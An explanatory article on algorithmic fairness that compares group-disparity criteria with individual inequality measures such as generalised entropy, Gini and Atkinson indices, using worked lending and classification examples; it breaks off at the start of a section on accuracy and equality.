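# Group disparity and individual inequality as measures of fairness

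## What is the difference between a group gap and individual inequality?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial, are fair. Most work in the field divides the population by sex or race and compares the groups' average outcomes. The difference between these averages is called the group gap, or group disparity. A smaller body of work borrows from the economics of income to measure how unequal outcomes are among individuals, regardless of group. Both measures are calculated from the same decisions, but one can rise while the other falls.

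A hypothetical lender has twenty applicants, ten from each of two groups. In each group, five people would repay a loan and five would default. The lender approves five people in each group, of whom two would repay and three would default. The approval rate is 50 per cent in both groups, and the error rates also match because the lender makes the same mistakes in each. The group gap is therefore zero, as it would be for a better lender who approved only the ten people who would repay. But the first lender approved six people who would default and refused six who would have repaid, so comparing the applicants one by one would show a great deal of inequality inside each group.

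If someone changes a decision system to shrink its group gap, do individuals' outcomes also become more equal? If not, which comparison should count?

### Decisions, labels and errors

A binary classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that takes a person's recorded features and returns one of two decisions. Here 1 is the favourable decision (the loan) and 0 is the unfavourable one. Each person also has a true label, *y*, which is 1 if they would repay and 0 if not. The classifier predicts this label, and the lender acts on the prediction, *ŷ*.

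A decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a favourable decision for someone with a favourable label, and a true negative is an unfavourable decision for someone with an unfavourable label. A false positive is a loan to someone who will default, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The true positive rate is the share of people with favourable labels who get the favourable decision, and the false positive rate is the share of people with unfavourable labels who get it. A group's selection rate is the share of all its members who get the favourable decision, and its base rate is the share whose true label is favourable. In both of the lender's groups, the selection rate and the base rate are 0.5, the true positive rate is 0.4 and the false positive rate is 0.6, so the lender's decisions are less accurate than coin tosses would be.

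In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that people who predict loan default often call default the "positive" class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

### Three ways to compare groups

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. For any two groups *a* and *b*,

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=b),$$

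where *A* is group membership. If the lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group, it must approve 30 of 60 in the other.

The formula for demographic parity does not include the true label, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections that follow from this omission. First, a lender could accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when a classifier has little training data on one group and so selects poorly within it. Second, when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier, because a perfect classifier selects each group at its own base rate.

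Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people whose true label is favourable:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=a, y=1) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=b, y=1).$$

If 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay get a loan in one group, 80 per cent of such applicants must get one in the other. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people with unfavourable labels:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=a, y=k) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=b, y=k), \quad k \in \{0,1\}.$$

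So if one in ten future defaulters in the first group gets a loan, one in ten in the second group must get one too. A perfect classifier passes both tests.

Demographic parity and equalised odds rarely hold together, and the algebra is short. Write *p* for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The group's selection rate is then TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). If two groups share both error rates, their selection rates differ by

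$$(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(p_a - p_b),$$

which is zero only if the base rates are equal or the predictions carry no information about the label. The conflict is large in real credit data. Barocas and colleagues took Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on about 174,000 people and chose score thresholds for four racial groups so that every group had the same acceptance rate. Subject to that, they maximised the lender's profit, assuming that a default costs six times what a good loan earns. The false positive rate in the Black group came out at more than three times the rate in the Asian group.

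The three criteria all compare averages. Predictions are zeros and ones, so their mean is the share of ones. A group's selection rate is therefore its mean prediction, and its true positive rate is the mean prediction among its members with *y* = 1. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Python fairness toolkit Fairlearn, writes all three criteria in terms of means. Fairlearn calculates the parity gap by subtracting the lowest group selection rate from the highest. For equalised odds, it takes the larger of the true positive gap and the false positive gap. The guide's example has eighteen people in three groups, with selection rates of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the parity gap is 0.25. The equalised odds gap is 1.0, the largest possible, but one of the two false positive rates used to calculate it is based on a single person.

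*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that a group's average outcome does not guarantee that outcome for any particular member. Two groups can have the same mean while their members fare very differently, as happened at the lender.

### Comparing individuals directly

An inequality index summarises how unequally something is distributed among people in a single number, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and grows as the amounts spread out. Economists developed such indices to measure income inequality, and the Gini index is the best known. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed applying them to classifiers. They give each person a benefit score for the decision received, which is lowest for a wrongful refusal, higher for a correct decision and highest for an undeserved favourable decision. They measure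 the inequality of these scores with an index from the generalised entropy family, chosen because it is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part.

Their opening illustration has ten people in three groups and two classifiers, C1 and C2:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
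| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C1 selects half of every group, so it meets demographic parity. It rejects two of the five people with favourable labels and accepts two of the five with unfavourable ones, and its inequality index is 0.2. C2 makes three errors of each kind, and its index is 0.3. Its selection rates for the three groups are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75.

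Suppose persons 1 and 3 swapped groups, with every label and decision unchanged. C1 would then select nobody in group 1 and three of the four people in group 2. The parity gap, which depends on who is in each group, would rise from zero to 0.75. The index would still be 0.2, because it depends only on how much each person receives. Economists call this property anonymity.

### Similar people, similar decisions

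In the fairness literature, "individual fairness" usually refers to something other than individual inequality, and using the same name for both causes confusion. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists the generalised entropy indices under individual fairness, beside a much older and quite different condition.

That older condition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their principle is that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar decisions. A classifier *M* assigns each person a probability for each decision. A distance *d* records how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and a second distance *D* records how different their probabilities are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people *x* and *x′*,

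$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x').$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* gives a college admissions example. Two applicants come from the same school and have nearly the same grades and test scores, but one has a poorer family. The distance between them is about 0.01. If the classifier gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7, it fails the condition, because the difference of 0.2 is larger than the distance.

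The similarity condition compares individuals by their features, whereas an inequality index compares them by what they receive. The condition therefore lacks anonymity, and someone must supply a measure of distance between individuals. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose one, but acknowledged that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework.

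The distance also determines how large a group gap the condition allows. Suppose that *d* runs from 0 to 1 and that *D* is the difference in the probability of a favourable decision. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest selection-rate gap a classifier can have while meeting the condition then equals the "Earthmover" distance between the two groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for it to coincide with the other. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees near-parity when the groups are close together, but not when they are far apart. In that case, requiring parity as well may leave little option except treating everybody alike. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that such clashes come from applying the measures bluntly, not from a conflict of principle.

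Speicher and colleagues make two objections to the similarity condition. The first is that a classifier can meet it by giving everyone the same outcome. A court would meet the condition by releasing every defendant before trial, even though only some of them will turn up for their hearings and commit no crime in the meantime. Fleisher gives a harsher example, an admissions system that rejects every applicant.

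Dwork and colleagues themselves cite the constant classifier as proof that some classifier always meets their condition. But they use the condition as a constraint, and choose among the classifiers that satisfy it by minimising a separate loss function, which scores how bad each decision is. A lender that wants its loans repaid will not pick the constant classifier. Group criteria have the same weakness, since, as Hardt and colleagues note, a constant prediction trivially achieves equalised odds. An inequality index also returns zero for a constant outcome if the benefit is simply the approval itself, and Speicher and colleagues avoid this only because their benefit scores take account of the true label. The complaint that a constant classifier satisfies the condition therefore succeeds against similar treatment as a full definition of fairness, but is much weaker against the constraint that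 Dwork and colleagues proposed. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition for fairness.

The second complaint is that a fair classifier still counts as fair if every decision is flipped. If two defendants had release probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, flipping changes them to 0.1 and 0.2, and the difference is still 0.1. A court that released exactly the defendants who would violate the terms of release would count as fair.

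Flipping every decision a classifier makes leaves its individual fairness unchanged, by design. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes this kind of fairness as "orthogonal to accuracy", because it doesn't depend on whether a label is correct. The loss function is supposed to rule out the flipped classifier, which would be inaccurate if the original was accurate. Flipping also leaves group gaps unchanged. For example, selection rates of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.4 and 0.5, and the gap remains 0.1.

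Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose a loss function that reflects its own preferences, and they describe a hostile advertiser who uses that freedom to drive away most of a minority without breaking their fairness condition. Some later researchers added a requirement that people with greater merit never do worse than people with less. Fleisher objects that existing oppression shapes how merit is distributed in a society, so a rule that tracks merit may reproduce the bias. His objection also applies to the index of Speicher and colleagues, who assume that each person's label in the data is the one they deserve.

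Another criticism is that the similarity condition gives only a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how unfair a classifier is. This problem is easier to fix. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* counts how often a classifier treats a test person and all similar people alike. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes in passing that one can also compute, on any finite dataset, how far differences in outcome exceed differences between people.

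### How debiasing methods work

A debiasing method changes a classifier, or the data behind it, to shrink a group gap, and it can act at three points. Before training, an engineer can transform the features to remove information about group membership. Any deterministic classifier trained on the new features alone then meets demographic parity. During training, the engineer can make the learning algorithm minimise its errors subject to a limit on the gap. This can preserve the most accuracy, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process. After training, the engineer can adjust the model's outputs, usually by setting a different score threshold for each group. The method of Hardt and colleagues also adjusts outputs after training. In its simplest form, it sets four probabilities of a favourable final decision, one for each combination of group and original decision. A linear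 program finds the values that minimise expected loss while equalising error rates between the groups. The method works on any finished model, though critics object that it openly holds different groups to different standards. Its solution may also involve a lottery, so two members of the same group with the same original decision can receive different final ones.

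## How does a generalised entropy index measure inequality and split it by group?

An engineer can check whether a debiasing method closed a group gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, but checking whether individuals' outcomes became more equal requires an inequality index. Economists have proposed many such indices. They narrow the choice by writing down axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable index ought to meet, and working out which formulas satisfy them. The examples below use incomes in thousands of pounds, but the same arithmetic works for any non-negative amount, including the benefit scores that Speicher and colleagues give to a classifier's decisions.

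### Six axioms

Anonymity, introduced above, means that the index stays the same if Ann, who earns 10, and Bob, who earns 30, swap incomes.

The zero-at-equality property means that equal incomes, such as 20 and 20, score zero. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger version in which only equal incomes score zero, so 10 and 30 must score above zero.

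Under replication invariance, incomes of 10 and 30 are as unequal as incomes of 10, 10, 30 and 30. We need this axiom to compare inequality between a test set of 1,000 people and one of 10,000.

The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle requires an inequality index to fall when a richer person gives income to a poorer one, provided the gift is less than half the gap between them, so that they don't change places. If three people earn 10, 30 and 50, and the middle one gives 5 to the poorest, the incomes become 15, 25 and 50, and the index must fall. Some simple measures fail this test, such as the richest person's share of all income, which is five ninths both before and after the gift.

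Scale invariance means that multiplying every income by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so incomes of 10 and 30 are as unequal as 20 and 60. Adding 10 to both incomes instead gives 20 and 40, which are less unequal. Under scale invariance, converting pounds to dollars has no effect on the index, but neither does halving everyone's income. As a condition on fairness, it is the most debatable of the six axioms, because the index stays the same when everyone loses the same proportion of their income.

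If the people with incomes 10 and 30 in the earlier example form group A and the person with 50 forms group B, replacing each income with its group's mean gives 20, 20 and 50. Any inequality left in this smoothed list is between the groups. An index is subgroup decomposable if the inequality of the original list always equals the inequality of the smoothed list plus a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group, where the weights depend only on the groups' sizes and means. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, points out that this condition only constrains an index when there are at least three people. Splitting two people gives two groups of one, and a group of one has no internal inequality.

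### The formula and the role of alpha

Write $b_i$ for the amount that person *i* receives, *n* for the number of people and $\mu$ for the mean amount. The generalised entropy index with parameter alpha is

$$GE_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,(b_i/\mu)^{\alpha} \;-\; 1\right].$$

Dividing each amount by the mean makes the index scale-invariant, and averaging over the *n* people makes it replication-invariant. When everyone has the mean amount, that average is 1 and the bracket is zero. The factor $\alpha(\alpha-1)$ keeps the index positive for unequal amounts, for any $\alpha$.

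That factor is zero when alpha is 0 or 1, so the formula fails there, but it approaches a definite limit in each case:

$$GE_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln(\mu/b_i), \qquad GE_1 = \frac{1}{n\mu}\sum_{i} b_i \ln(b_i/\mu).$$

Economists call $GE_0$ the mean log deviation and $GE_1$ the Theil index, after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. At alpha = 2 the formula simplifies to

$$GE_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2},$$

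where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This is half the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For incomes of 10, 30 and 50, the mean is 30 and the variance is 266.7, so the index is 266.7/1,800, or 0.148. After the middle person's gift of 5 to the poorest, it is 0.120.

The index has no fixed maximum, so a value of 0.2 cannot be read as 20 per cent. If one person out of *n* has everything, $GE_2$ equals (*n* − 1)/2, which is 499.5 for a thousand people.

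Alpha sets which part of the distribution counts most. The two lists in this table have the same mean, 30, and the same variance, but one contains a single poor person and the other a single rich one.

| Alpha | Incomes 10, 40, 40 | Incomes 20, 20, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.174 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.123 |

The list with the poor person is more unequal than the other list when alpha is 0 or 1, equally unequal when alpha is 2, and less unequal when alpha is 3. For the same reason, the ranking of two debiasing methods can depend on alpha.

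The effect of a small transfer on the index depends on alpha. Suppose someone with income *r* gives a pound to someone with a lower income *p*. The index falls in proportion to 1/*p* − 1/*r* at alpha = 0, to ln(*r*/*p*) at alpha = 1, and to *r* − *p* at alpha = 2. At alpha = 2, a transfer from someone with 20 to someone with 10 lowers the index as much as a transfer from someone with 120 to someone with 110. The first transfer lowers it about eight times as much as the second at alpha = 1, and 66 times as much at alpha = 0.

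The mean log deviation also becomes infinite if any income is zero. This is a practical drawback because Speicher and colleagues give every wrongful refusal a benefit of zero. They use alpha = 2 in their experiments.

### What Shorrocks proved

The reason to choose this family over other indices is a theorem about decomposability. In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks (1980) called an index additively decomposable if it equals a weighted sum of the subgroups' inequality values plus a contribution from the differences between their means. He derived all such indices, under fairly weak restrictions on their form, and showed that those that do not depend on the mean form a one-parameter family. Economists now call this family generalised entropy. It includes the squared coefficient of variation and two of Theil's formulas.

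Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, restates the main steps. Suppose an index is anonymous, smooth, zero only at equality, and additively decomposable. Shorrocks showed that it must then have the form

$$I = \frac{1}{\theta(\mu,n)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(b_i)-f(\mu)\right],$$

where *f* is a strictly convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and $\theta$ is a scaling factor that depends only on the mean and the number of people. The same $\theta$ fixes the weights, since a group with mean $\mu_g$ and $n_g$ members has weight $\theta(\mu_g,n_g)/\theta(\mu,n)$.

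Scale invariance leaves only three forms for *f*: a power of *b*, minus the logarithm of *b*, or *b* times its logarithm. Each may also include a linear term, but this drops out of the sum because differences from the mean add up to zero. The power gives the general formula above, and the other two give the mean log deviation and the Theil index, respectively. Replication invariance then makes $\theta$ proportional to *n*. Apart from a constant multiplier, these are the only smooth indices that satisfy all six axioms.

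Speicher and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, writing that Shorrocks showed generalised entropy to be the only differentiable family that is both replication-invariant and scale-invariant. They leave out decomposability, and without it the statement is false, because the square of $GE_2$ is differentiable and has both properties but lies outside the family. The omission has little effect on their own argument, since they want an index that splits by group. But it obscures the fact that the theorem gives an evaluator a reason to prefer generalised entropy to other indices only if they want to split inequality by group. The axioms also don't single out a value of alpha.

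### Deriving the split

At alpha = 2, the split by group follows from a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. A person's distance from the overall mean is the distance from their group's mean plus the group's own distance from the overall mean:

$$b_i-\mu = (b_i-\mu_g) + (\mu_g-\mu).$$

Square both sides and average over everyone. Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, $2(b_i-\mu_g)(\mu_g-\mu)$, but within each group these terms cancel, because the distances from a group's own mean add up to zero. This leaves

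$$\sigma^2 = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\sigma_g^2 + \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(\mu_g-\mu)^2,$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance inside group *g*. Now divide by $2\mu^2$. The left-hand side becomes $GE_2$. The last sum becomes the $GE_2$ of the smoothed list, in which everyone has their group's mean. In the middle sum, each group's variance is divided by the overall mean squared, whereas the group's own index, $GE_2(g)$, divides it by the group's mean squared. Correcting for this brings in the factor $(\mu_g/\mu)^2$:

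$$GE_2 = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 GE_2(g)}_{\text{within-group component}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\mu^2}\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(\mu_g-\mu)^2}_{\text{between-group component}}.$$

In an example with four people, group A has incomes of 10 and 30, and group B has incomes of 20 and 60. The group means are 20 and 40, and the overall mean is 30.

The squared distances from the overall mean are 400, 0, 100 and 900. Their average is 350, so overall inequality is 350/1,800, or 0.1944.

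For the between-group component, the smoothed incomes are 20, 20, 40 and 40. Each is 10 from the overall mean, so the variance is 100 and the component is 100/1,800, or 0.0556.

Group A has a variance of 100 and a mean of 20, so its index is 100/800, or 0.125. Group B has a variance of 400 and a mean of 40, so its index is 400/3,200, also 0.125. The indices match because B's incomes are double A's. Group A's weight is ½ × (20/30)², or 0.222, and group B's is ½ × (40/30)², or 0.889. The within-group component is 0.222 × 0.125 + 0.889 × 0.125 = 0.1389. Adding the between-group component of 0.0556 gives a total of 0.1944, up to rounding.

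### The weights

For any alpha, the weight of a group is

$$w_g = \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

At alpha = 0 this is the group's share of the population, and at alpha = 1 it is the group's share of all income. Jin and colleagues note that the weights sum to one only at these two values. At any other alpha, the formula for the index implies that they sum to 1 plus $\alpha(\alpha-1)$ times the between-group component, so they miss one whenever the group means differ. The same four people give these results:

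| Alpha | Weight of A | Weight of B | Index inside each group | Within-group component | Between-group component | Overall inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1438 | 0.1438 | 0.0589 | 0.2027 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.1308 | 0.1308 | 0.0566 | 0.1874 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.1250 | 0.1389 | 0.0556 | 0.1944 |

At alpha = 2 the within-group component is larger than the inequality inside either group, which could not happen if it were an average.

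Using the wrong weights can produce a negative between-group component, which is impossible. Komarova's analysis includes a case equivalent to two groups, a pair with incomes of 0 and 60 and a single person with an income of 60. The Theil index is 0.405 for all three people and 0.693 for the pair. Weighting the pair's index by its share of the population, two thirds, and subtracting the result from the overall index leaves a between-group component of −0.057. The correct weight is the pair's share of income, one half, which leaves 0.059.

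Komarova observes that applied economists often take the within-group component to be the inequality that would remain if the groups had equal means. Because of the weights, whether this is right depends on alpha and on how the means become equal. Suppose a government multiplies every income in group A by 1.5 and every income in group B by 0.75, so that both groups have incomes of 15 and 45. At alpha = 0, the remaining inequality is 0.1438, equal to the old within-group component. At alpha = 2, it is 0.125, less than the old component of 0.1389, because the change also altered the weights. If the government instead adds 10 to each income in A and takes 10 from each in B, the remaining inequality equals the old component at alpha = 2 but differs from it at alpha = 0.

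The between-group component is closely related to the group gap, but it is not the same number. With two groups that make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the population, the formula for alpha = 2 reduces to

$$\frac{p_A\,p_B\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2\mu^2}.$$

The between-group component is zero exactly when the gap between the groups is zero. Otherwise it also depends on the groups' sizes and on the overall mean. Speicher and colleagues give an example with people who have unfavourable labels, 70 per cent of them in group A and 30 per cent in group B. One classifier has false positive rates of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and another has 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, so the gap is 0.2 in both cases. If a correct refusal counts as a benefit of 1 and a false positive as 0, the between-group component is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. Speicher and colleagues attribute this difference to group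 size. The product of the groups' shares is the same for both classifiers, so size matters here only through its effect on the overall mean benefit, which is 0.26 for the first classifier and 0.34 for the second.

### Why the Gini coefficient leaves a remainder

The Gini coefficient, or Gini index, adds up the absolute difference in income for every pair of people and divides the total by $n^2\mu$. For the four people with incomes of 10, 30, 20 and 60, the differences add up to 160, and dividing by 480 gives a coefficient of 0.333.

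This sum can be split into pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. The pairs inside A and B have differences of 20 and 40, so the within-group part is 60/480, or 0.125. The four pairs that cross the groups have differences of 10, 50, 10 and 30, which add up to 100. If everyone had their group's mean, each of these four pairs would differ by 20, for a total of 80, so the between-group part is 80/480, or 0.167. The remaining 20/480, or 0.042, belongs to neither part.

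The remainder comes from one pair. The person in group A who earns 30 is richer than the person in group B who earns 20, although group B is richer on average. If differences kept their signs, this pair would count as −10 and the cross-group total would be 80. The Gini coefficient uses absolute values, so the pair counts as +10. If these two people swapped groups, everyone in B would be richer than everyone in A and the remainder would disappear. The squared distances behind $GE_2$ leave no remainder, because their cross terms cancel whether or not the groups overlap.

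Economists call the remainder the overlap term. Lambert and Decoster proved in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More* that, with two groups, scaling up the incomes of the poorer group increases the overlap term, which reaches its maximum when the two means are equal. This is awkward for evaluating debiasing, because many debiasing methods aim for equal group means.

Different weights cannot remove the problem. Suppose that group A has incomes of 10, 20 and 60, and that group B is one person with 40. The Gini coefficient is 0.370 within A and 0.327 overall. If A's incomes change to 7, 25 and 58, which have the same mean, the coefficient within A rises to 0.378, but the overall coefficient falls to 0.323. No positive weights based on group sizes and means could produce this result, since neither the sizes nor the means have changed. The Gini coefficient therefore lacks the property that *A Unified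 Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, calls subgroup consistency, which requires total inequality to rise when one group's inequality rises, no other group's falls, and all sizes and means stay fixed. Every generalised entropy index has this property, because its weights stay fixed when the sizes and means do.

Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, split the coefficient exactly into a within-group term and a between-group term, which qualifies the usual claim that no exact split is possible. They also proved that their split is the only one that satisfies their own axioms. The example above rules out a weighted sum of group coefficients plus the coefficient of the smoothed list, so their terms must mean something different from the components of a generalised entropy index. An evaluator who prefers the Gini coefficient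 can therefore split it exactly, but cannot compare the parts directly with those that Speicher and colleagues report.

### The Atkinson index

In 1970, the British economist Anthony Atkinson instead measured inequality by the social welfare lost to it, defining welfare as a sum over individuals of some function of income. The Atkinson index is the share of total income that a society could give up without loss of welfare if it divided the rest equally. A parameter ε, the degree of inequality aversion, sets how much more a pound is worth to a poor person than to a rich one.

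At ε = 1, welfare is the sum of the logarithms of incomes. The four people with incomes of 10, 30, 20 and 60 have a mean income of 30, but welfare would be the same if each had 24.5. The index is therefore 1 − 24.5/30, or 0.184.

Each Atkinson index is a rescaled generalised entropy index with alpha = 1 − ε. When ε = 1, the conversion is

$$A_1 = 1 - e^{-GE_0},$$

and for other positive values of ε it is

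$$A_\varepsilon = 1-\left[1+\alpha(\alpha-1)\,GE_\alpha\right]^{1/\alpha}.$$

The two indices in each pair always rank distributions in the same order, but after rescaling, the within-group and between-group parts no longer add up to the total. At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 0.134 inside each of the two groups and 0.057 for the smoothed list. These sum to 0.191, but the index for the full list is 0.184. The shares of income that remain, 1 minus each index, multiply to give the exact total share, since 0.866 × 0.943 = 0.816 = 1 − 0.184.

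*Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) explains why the two families are so close. Instead of an additive split, Shorrocks required only that overall inequality can be calculated by some rule from each group's size, mean and inequality value. He proved that every index meeting this weaker requirement is a monotonic transformation (a rescaling that preserves order) of an additively decomposable index. The Atkinson indices meet the requirement and are also subgroup consistent.

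The correspondence covers only part of the generalised entropy family, because inequality aversion means a positive ε, and so an alpha below 1. Speicher and colleagues use alpha = 2, which would require ε = −1, and a welfare function with that parameter would increase with inequality. Their index still falls whenever benefit moves from someone with more to someone with less, but it cannot be interpreted as the share of benefit lost to inequality.

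## How are a classifier's decisions turned into benefits that can be compared?

An inequality index needs an amount for each person. Incomes are already amounts, but a classifier only accepts or refuses, so someone has to choose a benefit function, which sets how much each outcome is worth to the person who receives it. The choice matters because two reasonable benefit functions can lead to opposite rankings of the same two classifiers.

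### The rule and its alternatives

Speicher and colleagues take the decision a person receives, subtract the label that person deserves, and add 1:

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1.$$

A wrongful refusal (a false negative) therefore has a benefit of 0, a correct decision has a benefit of 1, and a loan to someone who will default (a false positive) has a benefit of 2. Adding 1 prevents negative benefits, which many inequality indices cannot handle. A correct refusal has the same benefit as a correct approval, even though only one applicant gets a loan, because the rule compares what people get with what they deserve.

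Speicher and colleagues also list benefit functions that match the usual group criteria. A dash marks people whom the calculation leaves out.

| Criterion | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Equal false discovery rates | 1 | – | 0 | – |
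| Equal false omission rates | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Their individual measure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The false discovery rate is the share of approved applicants who will default, and the false omission rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. In every row except the last, groups have equal mean benefits exactly when the criterion holds.

Equalised odds has no row of its own because it needs two comparisons, one for each true label. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah used ideas from the economics of fair division in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* to prove that equalised odds can also be written as equal average utility across groups.

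### The ten-person example

The individual rule gives these benefits to the ten people described earlier:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit under C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit under C2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean benefit is 1 under both classifiers. The squared benefits average 1.4 under C1 and 1.6 under C2, so at alpha = 2 the indices are ½(1.4 − 1) = 0.2 and ½(1.6 − 1) = 0.3. (A diagram in the paper by Speicher and colleagues has C1's benefits reversed, with 2 for wrongful refusals and 0 for undeserved approvals. C1 makes two errors of each kind, so its index comes out the same.)

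Of the two classifiers, only C1 meets demographic parity, but its three groups have mean benefits of 1, 1.25 and 0.75, which gives a between-group component of 0.025. Under C2 every group has a mean benefit of 1, so the component is zero.

### What a group's mean benefit measures

Averaging the rule over the members of group *g* gives

$$\mu_g = 1 + s_g - p_g,$$

where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate and $p_g$ is its base rate. The between-group component is therefore zero exactly when the difference between selection rate and base rate is the same in every group. C2 selects each group at its own base rate, so it passes.

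C2 passes even though it makes the wrong decision about both members of group 1. It refuses the one who deserves approval and approves the one who doesn't, and their benefits of 0 and 2 average to 1. Its true positive rates in the three groups are 0, 0 and two thirds, so it fails equal opportunity as well as demographic parity.

Jin and colleagues call this condition "equal benefit" and state it in terms of errors: the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives must be the same in every group. They proved that a classifier with equalised odds meets the condition if the groups have equal base rates. If base rates differ, two groups with the same error rates have different mean benefits:

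$$\mu_a - \mu_b = -(1 - \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR})(p_a - p_b).$$

If two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and their base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, their mean benefits are 0.96 and 1.08. The group with a larger share of deserving applicants has the lower mean benefit because the lender wrongly refuses a larger share of its applicants and wrongly approves a smaller share. Under demographic parity, the selection rates are equal, so the mean benefits differ by exactly as much as the base rates do. An evaluator who wants the between-group component to track demographic parity or equal opportunity has to use the row for that criterion in the table.

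### From errors to the index

At alpha = 2, the overall index depends only on how many errors of each kind the classifier makes. Write *f* for false positives and *m* for false negatives, each as a share of the whole population. The mean benefit is 1 + *f* − *m*. Squared benefits are 4 for a false positive, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a false negative, so they average 4*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*), or 1 + 3*f* − *m*. Hence

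$$GE_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1+3f-m}{(1+f-m)^2} - 1\right] = \frac{f+m-(f-m)^2}{2(1+f-m)^2}.$$

When the two kinds of error are equally common, the index is simply *f*, which explains the values of 0.2 and 0.3 above. Otherwise the mix of errors matters as well as their number. All three classifiers in this table are 80 per cent accurate:

| Errors | Mean benefit | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 20% false negatives | 0.8 | 0.125 |
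| 10% of each | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| 20% false positives | 1.2 | 0.056 |

The benefits in the first and last rows have the same variance, 0.16, but the indices differ because the formula divides by the square of the mean, which false positives raise and false negatives lower. If a lender never wrongly refuses anyone, its index peaks at 0.0625, when a third of its decisions are false positives, and falls as that share rises further. If a lender's only errors are false negatives, and they make up a share *m* of its decisions, its index is *m*/(2(1 − *m*)), which has no upper limit.

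### Accuracy and equality

A perfectly accurate classifier gives everyone a benefit of 1, so its inequality index is zero. When classifiers make errors, the more accurate one does not always distribute benefits more equally. Speicher and colleagues show this with a population whose recorded features are all identical, so a classifier cannot distinguish between people.

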